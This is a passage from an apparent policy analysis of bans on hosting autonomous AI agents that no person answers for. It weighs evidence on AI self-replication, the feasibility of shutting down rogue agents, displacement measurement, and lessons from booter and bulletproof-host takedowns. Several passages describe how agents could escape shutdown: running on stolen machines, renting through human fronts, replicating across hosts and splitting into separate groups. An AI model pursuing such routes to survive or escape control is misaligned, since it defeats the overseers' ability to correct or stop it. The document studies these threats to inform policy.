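An agent doesn't need a host if someone runs it on their own computer. Allen and colleagues cite a developer's claim that a model with 40 billion parameters can run on a single RTX 3090, an older gaming card. Running a GPU all day at 350 watts would cost about $1.26 in electricity, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The wattage is based on *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, which estimates that miners of Pearl, a cryptocurrency, were using the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and 112 megawatts.

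Someone still has to buy the card, house it and repair it. If that person knows about the agent and can unplug it, they are in practice answerable for it, though investigators may not be able to identify them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Governments can try to track large clusters, but a gaming card running an agent in a spare room looks like any other gaming card. Investigators would usually have to start from a victim's complaint, a payment or a network address.

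An agent running on a machine without the owner's permission needs no identity, money or willing helper. The agent that Symantec found was built to steal inference in this way, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident also ran on other people's machines. Such machines are unreliable, because the owner may notice the load, install an update or replace the computer. A supply ban doesn't cover them, because nobody is supplying them. Breaking into them is already a crime, so governments can do little except help owners secure and clean them. A ban that worked well against every other substitute would still leave this one, and could make it more attractive.

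### The survey on "unstoppable autonomous agents"

The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spanning several universities, published the survey by Allen and colleagues in June 2026 and revised it in August. The survey briefly discusses "unstoppable autonomous agents", meaning those that cannot be shut down. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The discussion gives no example of one in operation.

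The survey reports that existing models could copy themselves within one machine, but that copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". It bases this on RepliBench, a set of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Models completed many of the component tasks, including setting up machines at cloud providers, but could not complete the whole sequence and struggled particularly with identity verification. RepliBench tests the steps separately, and AISI used simulated cloud providers and payment companies where possible. The tests date from 2025, so the models were already old when the survey appeared.

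More recently, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* found that models could copy themselves onto other machines, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that most flagship models could write working self-copying programs. The first result came out in May, a month before the survey, whose discussion does not mention it. Because of that result, "out of reach" no longer holds for poorly protected machines. But the models did not have to open an account with a host or prove who they were, so the experiment did not test the obstacle that the survey singled out. No published test appears to have repeated RepliBench's identity tasks with the much more capable models of late 2026.

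This may limit what a ban on hosting can achieve. Identity checks strengthen a barrier that models have not yet been shown to pass, but agents have shown they can copy themselves by a route that avoids it.

The survey leaves open who could detect and shut down an agent on infrastructure where no single party has the authority to intervene, and whom financial regulators could pursue if no human directs the agent's payments. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not anticipate software that makes transactions with no human involved, or tokens that buy computing power.

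### Could anyone shut them all down?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether keeping such agents off computers is feasible. Those who think it is argue that although crime is hard to prevent, stopping criminals' software from paying for compute is relatively easy, because the software has to approach a business that can refuse it. They say that tests meant to block automated sign-ups already stop many agents, and that failed attempts would give defenders time to learn before any agent succeeded on a large scale. They also expect a large operation to be easier to notice. Copies of one agent would tend to rely on the same method, they argue, so closing one gap could stop many of them.

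Their opponents reply that GPUs are scattered around the world, some sellers ask few questions, and an agent with money can find people to help it. A machine running one model doesn't use enough electricity to stand out. If an agent's copies formed separate groups with different suppliers, finding one group would not lead investigators to the rest. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, which ran the May test, says the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. Another expert in the same article compares the test environment to "soft jelly", meaning that real networks would be harder to break into. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to automate familiar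 attacks.

The optimists' evidence about sign-up barriers is getting old, and it doesn't cover an agent with a human accomplice. It also describes the typical host, but an agent can apply to many hosts and needs only one to be careless. The pessimists have no case of an agent surviving a determined attempt to remove it. Spore.fun's agents had cryptocurrency, sealed machines and a decentralised network, yet nearly all were gone within five months without any ban.

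Companies are working on faster shutdowns. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is "no single plug to pull" for a powerful system spread across many computers, so developers are combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. OpenAI says it aims to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems. These tools are most useful on a company's own systems, so they may be less useful against an unaffiliated agent running on someone else's.

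Governments would face a harder problem if agents had spread across many countries. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue agents, and found that they needed to establish who was behind it to shape an international response. In another RAND paper, Vermeer explores three options that the United States might use alone against a rogue AI spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to counter it. The first two would do enormous damage to everyone else. No government would use them to remove a few agents that sell blog posts, so any proportionate policy would probably leave some agents running.

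### Preventing survival and limiting scale

Much of this dispute is about two different goals. One is to leave an agent with no machine to run on anywhere, and the other is to limit the number of agents or the computing available to them. Even people who doubt that anyone could eliminate these agents tend to accept that governments and companies could keep them off most of the world's GPUs.

If every host except Akash refused unaffiliated agents, and they had only the 250 GPUs that stood idle there in early 2026, 250 agents could run with one GPU each. Even if all those GPUs were H100s, they could run only 15 copies of DeepSeek-R1. A single agent could easily keep running, but there would not be enough capacity for thousands of agents running their own advanced models. Akash's idle processor cores could support thousands of agents, but those agents would need to buy inference from someone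 else, which is another reason for a ban to cover companies that sell access to models.

Rising prices would tighten the limit. Soon after the public release of software for mining Pearl in May 2026, the price of budget GPUs on vast.ai rose by 90% within two weeks, and the share in use went from 57% to 94%. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* considers Pearl a likely cause but cannot rule out others. Many refused agents looking for new hosts at once could raise prices in a similar way, and they would have to pay those prices themselves. If the example agent used a budget GPU instead of its server, a 90% price rise would increase its bill from $3.60 to $6.84 a day, an increase equal to about two-thirds of its $5 surplus. Higher prices would also attract new suppliers, as Pearl's rewards attracted GPU owners, so the limit would probably loosen over time.

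How much a limit on scale helps depends on the harm. Spam and petty fraud grow with the number of agents, so cutting 10,000 agents to 250 would remove most of the problem. But a single agent that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous by itself, and a ban that leaves it one machine to run on does not remove the danger. The remaining agents can also multiply again if copies start faster than hosts shut them down, so hosts would have to keep refusing agents for as long as any remained.

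## Measuring whether a ban removes activity or moves it

When unaffiliated agents disappear from the hosts a ban covers, they may have stopped running or moved elsewhere. Criminologists face the same question about crime when police clear a street corner. Their methods are more useful for studying agent bans than their findings are.

### What can change when activity moves

In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, Guerette (2009) distinguishes five kinds of displacement, in which offenders change the place, time, method, target or type of crime to keep offending. He treats separately replacement, in which new offenders take over from those who have gone.

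| What changes | Street crime | Unaffiliated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar moves to the next street | It rents from a host in another country |
| Time | Dealers wait for a crackdown to end | It goes quiet until hosts relax their checks |
| Method | A burglar uses the front door after the city gates the alley | It rents through a front or runs on a stolen machine |
| Target | A burglar robs shops instead of homes | It scams the users of a different platform |
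| Type of offence | A robber turns to petty theft | It turns from spam to fraud |
| Replacement | A new dealer takes over the corner | Someone launches a new agent to do the same work |

Evaluators of an agent ban also have to check whether new agents have replaced the removed ones, because anyone can download an open-source agent such as Automaton. If hosts remove 50 agents and people launch 50 new ones elsewhere, no agent has moved, but there is as much activity as before. Regulators would then need to find the people launching agents, whereas if the old agents had moved, they would need to find the hosts that took them in.

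A ban can reduce harm even if it displaces some activity. Guerette calls displacement benign if the new activity does less harm than the old, and malign if it does more. If 100 agents leave a large host and 50 of them reappear on a decentralised market, the ban has halved their number. But if those 50 have switched from selling blog posts to stealing passwords, the ban may have made things worse.

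A restriction can also reduce activity it doesn't directly target. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know how far the restriction extends, or may decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the effort. Guerette gives an example close to a hosting ban. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had switched to other crimes.

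An agent ban could have a similar effect if people stopped launching agents because they expected every host to refuse them. Hosts outside the ban might also start checking customers to avoid accepting those that other hosts had refused. Uncertainty about which hosts check would probably affect the agents themselves less, since an agent can easily find out by applying to all of them.

### The weighted displacement quotient

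Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a measure of how much activity moves. It compares counts from before and after the restriction in a target area, a neighbouring area where activity might go, and a control area that the restriction shouldn't affect. Dividing the target and neighbouring counts by the control count removes changes that would have happened anyway.

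quotient = (neighbour after ÷ control after − neighbour before ÷ control before) ÷ (target after ÷ control after − target before ÷ control before)

Suppose the hosts covered by a ban had 100 suspected unaffiliated agents before it and 40 afterwards. On a decentralised market outside the ban, the number rose from 50 to 80. The number of agents with verified owners, used as the control, stayed at 1,000.

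quotient = (80/1,000 − 50/1,000) ÷ (40/1,000 − 100/1,000) = 0.03 ÷ −0.06 = −0.5

Half of the lost activity moved to the market. A quotient below −1 would mean activity rose more in the neighbouring area than it fell where the ban applied, so the ban increased activity overall. A positive quotient would mean activity fell in the neighbouring area too.

The quotient covers only the neighbours the evaluator chose. If another 20 agents had moved onto stolen machines that nobody was monitoring, displacement would account for five-sixths of the reduction, but the quotient would still be −0.5. The quotient is also meaningless if activity in the target area hardly changed, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any result.

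In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, Cahill (2011) applied the measure to the rebuilding of public housing in Milwaukee and Washington. The results suggested diffusion in Washington but were mixed in Milwaukee, where they varied with the area and period she chose. She recommends the quotient for its simplicity but warns that it is only descriptive, so it can't show whether a change is larger than chance would produce.

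With numbers this small, the net reduction in the example, 60 − 30 = 30 agents, could be due to chance. If the counts varied as independent random events do, the standard error would be about 18, so the reduction would not pass the usual test of two standard errors. With ten times as many agents in every group, the same percentages would pass easily. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because agents that share a host or an operator tend to disappear together.

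Even specialists can make mistakes with the quotient. Guerette illustrates it with a project in Lancashire, England, and reports a value of 0.41, but his crime counts give 0.26. Both values indicate diffusion, and his estimate that the project prevented about 131 crimes is correct. Evaluators should publish the counts with the quotient so that others can check it.

### What reviews of crime displacement found

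Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for example by improving locks or lighting. Many of the evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, some of them several times.

| What could change | Times examined | Showed displacement | Showed diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
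| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common. In the 13 studies with enough data for a comparison, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the original reduction, so the projects still had a net benefit. Many of the other studies had weak designs, and Guerette treats the percentages as a rough guide.

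Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, combined 16 studies and found that crime fell where police concentrated their efforts. Changes in nearby areas leaned towards diffusion but were not statistically significant. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), which covers larger areas, combined 20 of the 43 studies it identified and found no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

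The largest of these reviews is *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019). Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests when police concentrated on small high-crime places, although the average effect was small. Forty tests also measured effects nearby, and the benefits were more likely to spread to surrounding areas than crime was to move there.

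A very large experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned extra policing and city services across 1,919 streets. In most cases, crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. In an earlier working paper (2019), they could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%. Property crime moved most easily, but there were signs that homicide and rape fell across the city.

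One explanation they offer is that people with a lasting motive look for another opportunity, while crimes of passion may not happen. An agent that must earn money to keep running is closer to the first group. Braga and colleagues suspect that the Bogotá results were contaminated, because streets in the experiment were next to each other and extra policing on one could affect the next. An experiment with hosts would have the same problem on a larger scale, since an agent can reach any host as easily as any other.

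### Why software may move more easily

Street crime often stays in one place because moving is hard. Offenders prefer places they know, so they are less likely to move to places farther away. Moving may also require them to learn new skills or enter another gang's territory. Some quit instead, as many women did after police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London. They had seen the work as easy money and did not think it was worth the extra risk.

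Few of these obstacles apply to an agent. A host on another continent may be as easy to use as one nearby, and a copy of an agent has all the skills of the original from the start. The low displacement rates in the crime reviews therefore can't be used to forecast displacement under a hosting ban. The reviews are also weakest on the changes that matter most for agents. Nearly half of the examinations looked for changes of place, and only 49 looked for changes of method, which would include switching to a front or a stolen machine.

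Some agents would still stop, such as forgotten ones with no copies and those without the savings to pay another deposit. Displacement will probably be lowest among these agents and highest among those that replicate or have a person who profits from them. An evaluator should report the groups separately, because the removal of 1,000 forgotten agents could hide that every profitable one had moved. Taking down services that sell cyberattacks is a closer comparison than policing street crime, because the offenders also depend on rented computers.

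### Prices and new suppliers

A ban can also reduce activity by making computing more expensive. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrencies that reward useful computing, uses a standard model of the market for inference, in which customers buy the same amount or less as the price rises, and the price settles where supply equals demand. A similar model can describe the part of the hosting market that accepts customers for whom no person is answerable.

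Let *d* be the percentage by which agents cut their use of computing when the price rises by 1%. Let *s* be the percentage by which suppliers outside the ban, old and new, increase what they offer for the same rise. If both stay constant:

share of activity remaining = (share of capacity remaining)^(*d* ÷ (*d* + *s*))

The table shows the fall in activity if a ban removed half of the capacity open to unaffiliated agents.

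| | No new supply (*s* = 0) | Slow entry (*s* = 1) | Fast entry (*s* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents insensitive to price (*d* = 0.5) | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| Agents sensitive to price (*d* = 2) | 50% | 37% | 21% |

Without new supply, activity falls by half in both cases, but the price rises by 41% if agents are sensitive to it and quadruples if they aren't. A high price attracts suppliers, so when agents are insensitive to price, a ban may look successful at first and then lose most of its effect. An evaluation that ended after three months could miss this.

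Nobody has measured how sensitive unaffiliated agents are to price. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes independent developers building prototypes as highly sensitive, and businesses that have built AI into their products as much less so. People who run agents as experiments probably resemble the developers. An agent that pays its costs from its own earnings may not react until higher prices use up its surplus, and then stop completely. The agent in the earlier example could pay up to twice as much for hosting before it lost money, so a 41% rise wouldn't stop it. The effect on the whole population depends on how many agents are close to breaking even.

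How quickly new suppliers enter depends on the hardware. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that the cost of running a model falls as suppliers use their machines more fully, but hardware availability sets a hard limit. New suppliers would therefore take longer to replace lost GPUs than lost small servers, which need no scarce chips. Idle machines, such as those on Akash, have the same effect as fast entry because their owners can rent them out immediately. Bans on Bitcoin mining offer evidence on how quickly computing moves when one country shuts it out.

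The model also assumes that demand changes only with price. But better AI models could make many more agents profitable in the year a ban began, so the number of agents might rise even if the ban was working.

### What to record before a ban starts

An evaluator can't reconstruct most of the necessary evidence later, so the records should start well before the ban, ideally at least a year.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
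|---|---|
| Weekly counts of suspected agents at covered hosts, likely substitutes and a control group | Whether activity fell, moved or was already changing |
| How hosts look for agents, and the share of planted test agents they find | Whether there are fewer agents or only fewer sightings |
| The share of hosts that accept a test customer with no answerable person | Whether suppliers obey the ban |
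| Prices and waiting times for small servers and GPUs | Whether computing became scarcer, and how fast suppliers entered |
| Victims' reports, with the type of harm and the loss | Whether agents changed methods or turned to worse offences |
| Wallets and software linked to known agents | Whether an agent moved or a new one replaced it |
| Ordinary customers whom hosts refused or suspended | What the ban cost other people |
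| Dates of model releases, takedowns and chip shortages | Whether something else explains the change |

The evaluator should name the likely substitutes in advance, choosing them by how well they would suit a refused agent rather than by location. A host that takes cryptocurrency and requires no documents is a better choice than the competitor located closest to the covered host. The group should also be fairly small, because an extra 30 agents would stand out on a market that had 50 but not among all the world's hosts.

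Choosing a control is harder. POP Center's *Step 48*, from a manual for police analysts, gives an example in which crime falls by 25 in the target area, rises by 10 next door and stays the same in a distant area. An analyst who used the area next door as the control would conclude that the project had prevented 35 crimes. If the extra 10 crimes had moved there from the target area, the correct figure would be 15. In the agent example, the same mistake would turn a net reduction of 30 into one of 90. Hosts outside the ban are a poor control because refused agents are likely to move to them.

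Agents with verified owners may be a better control group, since new models and hardware prices affect them too. But an unaffiliated agent could be counted in this group if a person or company posed as its owner, so evaluators would need to check a sample of the owners.

Without a control, an evaluator could credit a ban with a decline that had other causes. A government that had introduced a ban in January 2025 could have cited the collapse of Spore.fun's agents by that May as proof that the ban worked. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the next few months would probably look better even without a ban.

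### When agents become harder to see

The most serious error would be to mistake hidden agents for agents that have stopped. A hosting ban gives agents and their operators a direct reason to hide. Guerette warns that offenders can move to places that provide no data or switch to crimes that victims rarely report, so even the crime reviews may understate displacement.

Suppose 1,000 unaffiliated agents are running before a ban and hosts detect 40% of them, or 400. After the ban, 800 are still running, but many use fronts or sealed processors, so hosts detect only 10%, or 80. The official count has fallen by 80%, although the real number has fallen by only 20%. If the ban instead made hosts search harder and they detected 60% of the remaining 800, the count would rise from 400 to 480 and the ban would seem to have failed.

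Planting test agents can help correct the count, because the share of them that hosts find can be used to estimate the share of real agents found. Suppose hosts detect 80 real agents, which is 10% of the total. If they also find 10% of the test agents, dividing 80 by 0.1 gives the correct total of 800. This requires test agents that are as hard to find as real ones. If they were easier to find and hosts detected 40% of them, the estimate would be only 200.

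Victims' reports provide a separate check. If investigators trace reports to 60 agents and hosts have detected 6 of them, that again suggests that hosts find about 10% of agents. The method works only if agents that harm people are no easier or harder for hosts to detect than the rest. It also can't count agents that avoid both hosts and victims, such as one that trades tokens from a home computer.

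The number of accounts hosts suspend is a particularly poor measure of success. It rises when hosts work harder, when they make more mistakes and when the same agent keeps returning under new names. One operator with hundreds of agents, as in the Hugging Face attack, can also inflate the total. Evaluators should count operators as well as agents where they can, and report how much computing the agents use and how much harm they do.

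## What happened when cybercrime services and their hosts were shut down

A booter is a website that attacks other people's computers for a fee. The customer enters an internet address, and the booter floods the computer at that address with so much traffic that it stops responding. A month's subscription costs from a few dollars to about $20, and a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

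Like many unaffiliated agents, booters are small online businesses that run on rented machines, often take cryptocurrency and can change suppliers quickly. Police have closed them repeatedly, and researchers have counted attacks before and after the closures. These counts are some of the best measurements of what happens when an online service loses its infrastructure.

### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

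On December 14, 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Visitors to the seized domains saw a police notice. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On May 5, 2023, police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the first wave. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

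Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four counts of attacks over two years. Two came from honeypots, decoy machines that look useful to attackers and record each attempt to exploit them. The network security company Netscout supplied the third, based on alerts from its customers. For the fourth, the researchers collected the running totals that booters display to impress customers, checking 207 sites every Monday. They tested whether attacks had fallen below the level expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

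| Count | Weekly attacks before December 2022 | Weekly attacks just after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| Netscout, attack type typical of booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% |

These figures are rounded, and Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. All four declines were statistically significant. Netscout's count of the other main type of attack, which booters use less, also fell, but not significantly. Attacks recovered within about six weeks at most, and the Hopscotch count later rose above its earlier level. A 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents slightly less than two weeks' worth of attacks.

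Even that may overstate the effect of the seizures. Police acted 11 days before Christmas, and two of the four counts had also fallen significantly around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the measured fall as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved. The May 2023 wave had no clear effect on any of the counts.

The seizures damaged individual booters more than the market. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never returned. The other 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites got 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site also fell, from eight hours to two.

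Attacks recovered even though the returning booters had lost most of their visitors. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. New, smaller booters supplied the rest, and none gained a large share. In Guerette's terms, the supply side recovered mostly through replacement rather than displacement. Customers, however, probably moved to other booters. Many already knew where else to go, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them.

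### Why some measures lasted longer

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied earlier police action using one set of honeypots and the attack totals that booters reported. It found five periods between 2016 and 2019 when attacks fell well below the expected level, and matched each to an event. The last column of the table below is the size of each fall multiplied by its length.

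| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| Seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

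Collier and colleagues acknowledge that looking for falls in attacks first and explanations afterwards makes it easy to credit the wrong event. They don't conclude that court cases work, because the effects differed widely between countries and other events were disrupting the market around the time of the Mirai sentencing. They are more confident about the effects of takedowns, partly because the pattern across countries makes sense. The Webstresser takedown reduced attacks in the United States and several European countries but had no significant effect in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

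The longest effect came when HackForums, a large hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. It did so after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The removal did not close any booters, but it made them harder for new customers to find. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members and then closed too. For a hosting ban, the nearest equivalent would be closing the sites where people compare hosts that do not vet their customers. That would do little to stop an agent that can search the web and test hosts itself, but it could slow down people looking for somewhere to launch one.

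The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters. Some of their customers moved to smaller sites, which sometimes malfunctioned under the extra demand. The remaining large booter ended up with about 60% of the market. In 2022 police seized more than three times as many domains, but the two largest booters survived, which may be why the effect was shorter. This comparison is somewhat uncertain, however, because Vu and colleagues describe the 2018 recovery as taking about six weeks as well, whereas the original estimate was at least ten. Kopp and colleagues also found a smaller fall in 2018.

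From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets had been rising, but they levelled off during the campaign while attacks on American targets kept rising. Attacks on British targets began rising again within a few months of the last adverts. Collier and colleagues think the campaign put off new customers, many of whom believed that booters were more or less legal. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts in other European countries had mixed, short-term results.

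Payment companies have also had some effect. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway until police arrested its operators. An agent that sells to ordinary people could lose customers in the same way, even if it can easily pay its own host in cryptocurrency.

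### McColo and the fall in spam

Booter seizures mostly removed web addresses, but action against a host can remove the machines behind many services at once. The best-known example is McColo, a hosting company in California. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected it to the internet cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. McColo had housed the servers that controlled six major botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals used remotely to send spam.

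Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and confirmed a large drop. For some customers, the provider rejected messages sent to addresses that didn't exist. It rejected up to 900,000 of these on some days before the shutdown and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

Estimates of the worldwide fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. *Another one bytes the dust*, by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, puts it at about 60% and suggests that the low estimates counted only spam that got past filters. Those filters already blocked most botnet spam, so the amount getting through barely changed when botnet spam fell. Someone evaluating an agent ban could likewise underestimate its effect by counting only the agents that passed a host's checks.

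On November 15, McColo found a reseller that reconnected it for a few hours, and the botnets began sending spam again until another network company cut the link. This is much stronger evidence that the shutdown reduced spam than a drop after the takedown alone, because any other explanation would also have to account for the brief return.

The drop in spam after the McColo shutdown was still temporary. The German email company Eleven saw spam return to its old level in the first week of February 2009, about 12 weeks after the shutdown, according to a press release in Dark Reading (*Eleven*, 2009). Google's Postini division dated the recovery to the second half of March, at least 18 weeks after the shutdown (Hines, *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking*, 2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that spam had returned to its earlier volume.

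Spam took longer to recover than booter attacks, probably because the criminals had more to rebuild. The infected computers received commands from servers at McColo's addresses, so Spamhaus expected that the gangs would have to infect many more machines with software that connected to other addresses. Finding another host was easier. Within days, some of the control servers were moving to Russia, and many had come to McColo from Intercage, another American host that had gone offline no more than two months earlier.

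### Bulletproof hosts since 2025

Many criminals now rent from bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance for internet providers from New Zealand's NCSC, warns that these hosts increasingly resell machines they have leased or stolen from lawful companies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says they also spread their customers across several networks, so blocking a whole network can miss much of the activity and cut off innocent users.

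Governments have sanctioned some of these hosts, making it illegal for people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with them. The best-documented failure is the EU's sanctions against Stark Industries in May 2025. News of the sanctions leaked 12 days in advance, and Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* found that Stark had begun moving infrastructure to other companies in April, before the leak. By late June it was operating as THE.Hosting under a Dutch company, WorkTitans, with little disruption to its customers. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) adds that the EU had overlooked MIRhosting, the Dutch provider of one of Stark's two main internet connections.

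A year later, Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested the men who ran WorkTitans and MIRhosting on suspicion of breaking the sanctions, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026). THE.Hosting's customers received a message that their data was permanently lost. MIRhosting's founder denies that the change of company was meant to evade sanctions. The seizure must have disrupted customers far more than the change of name had, but nobody has published figures on how many left or whether attacks fell.

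The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host, in July 2025. Silent Push, a security company, then saw Aeza's internet addresses moving to a network that already held more than 2,100 addresses, though its identifying number dated only from July 10. In November the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, saying Aeza had used the British company to move its infrastructure, according to Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*. VSquare reported that Aeza could continue to operate in the EU, which had not sanctioned it.

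The United States, Britain and Australia also sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host, that November. Joint action leaves a host fewer countries to move to, but no one has published a measurement of its effect on Media Land's customers.

The most recent large case is Virtualine. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of this year's illicit payments to the bulletproof hosts tracked by the analysis firm TRM Labs. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine sold customers a plan under which it would move their servers to an unrelated shell company if police made an official request.

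In October 2026 the FBI seized Virtualine's main domain, but within hours the company was posting on a second one, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Dutch police did more lasting damage by seizing dozens of its servers, which took hundreds of virtual machines offline and gave police data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Silent Push found that parts of the network were still reachable but few other networks were carrying its traffic, which is usually a sign of serious trouble. It is too early to know whether Virtualine will recover or where its customers will go.

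### What made an effect last

Shutdowns are more effective when a few suppliers dominate the market, but only if the operation reaches the largest ones. McColo hosted the control servers for six botnets, and the 2018 operation closed two of the three biggest booters. The 2022 seizures hit many more sites but left the two largest in business. A regulator with limited staff would therefore do better to target the few hosts that serve the most unaffiliated agents than to close as many hosts as possible.

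How hard it is to rebuild may matter even more. A booter could replace a domain in hours. A host that loses its network number can get a new one in two to five business days, according to official advice cited by Help Net Security, and then move the same addresses to it. Help Net Security also reports Silent Push's count of 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their network numbers in the past year, but many of those losses may have caused only a few days' disruption. The spammers needed months because they had to infect computers again. Seizing machines and the data on them should also make rebuilding hard for a host and its customers, although there are no before-and-after counts yet from the Dutch cases to prove it.

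Loss of trust can ruin a supplier without reducing the whole trade. Customers abandoned the booters that came back, but attacks recovered because customers could buy them elsewhere. The whole market would shrink only if customers distrusted every supplier. The NCA tried to create that kind of doubt with fake booters, but visitors lost interest in them within about a week. Vu and colleagues did find more fear of arrest on HackForums than in the past, and fewer people claiming that booters were legal. Police have 3,000 customers' records, which could have a similar effect on bulletproof hosting.

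Takedowns would have to be frequent to keep attacks down. The two waves of booter takedowns were 20 weeks apart. If the first cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, the average reduction over the 20 weeks was 9%. Keeping attacks 30% lower all year would take almost nine equally effective waves, and the second wave had no measurable effect. It mainly hit operators who had already shown that they were willing to start again.

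Repeated shutdowns may work better when police target the service that customers moved to. Google took action against IPIDEA, a service that routes traffic through other people's home devices, in early 2026, and IPIDEA's competitor NetNut became much more popular. In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). A researcher who tracks these services expects a big impact because NetNut had absorbed so much of the demand, but no count of activity after the seizure is available yet.

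### What carries over to AI agents

The trade in booters and bulletproof hosting is already illegal, and lawful suppliers are supposed to refuse it. Even so, operators had registered 43 of the 49 domains seized in December 2022 through American companies. Most of those companies probably did not know what the sites were for, or did not check until the police asked. Some operators also hide their identities. According to the US Treasury, as reported in The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026), the administrator of First VPN, a service popular with ransomware gangs, used false names to rent from companies that might otherwise have turned him away. A ban on hosting unaffiliated agents would face both problems from the start.

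The six-week recovery is a poor guide to how agents would recover. A booter that loses its domain still has its software, its servers and an operator to reconnect them, but an agent that loses its only machine may never return. An agent with copies elsewhere is more like the booter market as a whole, where surviving and new services made up for the losses.

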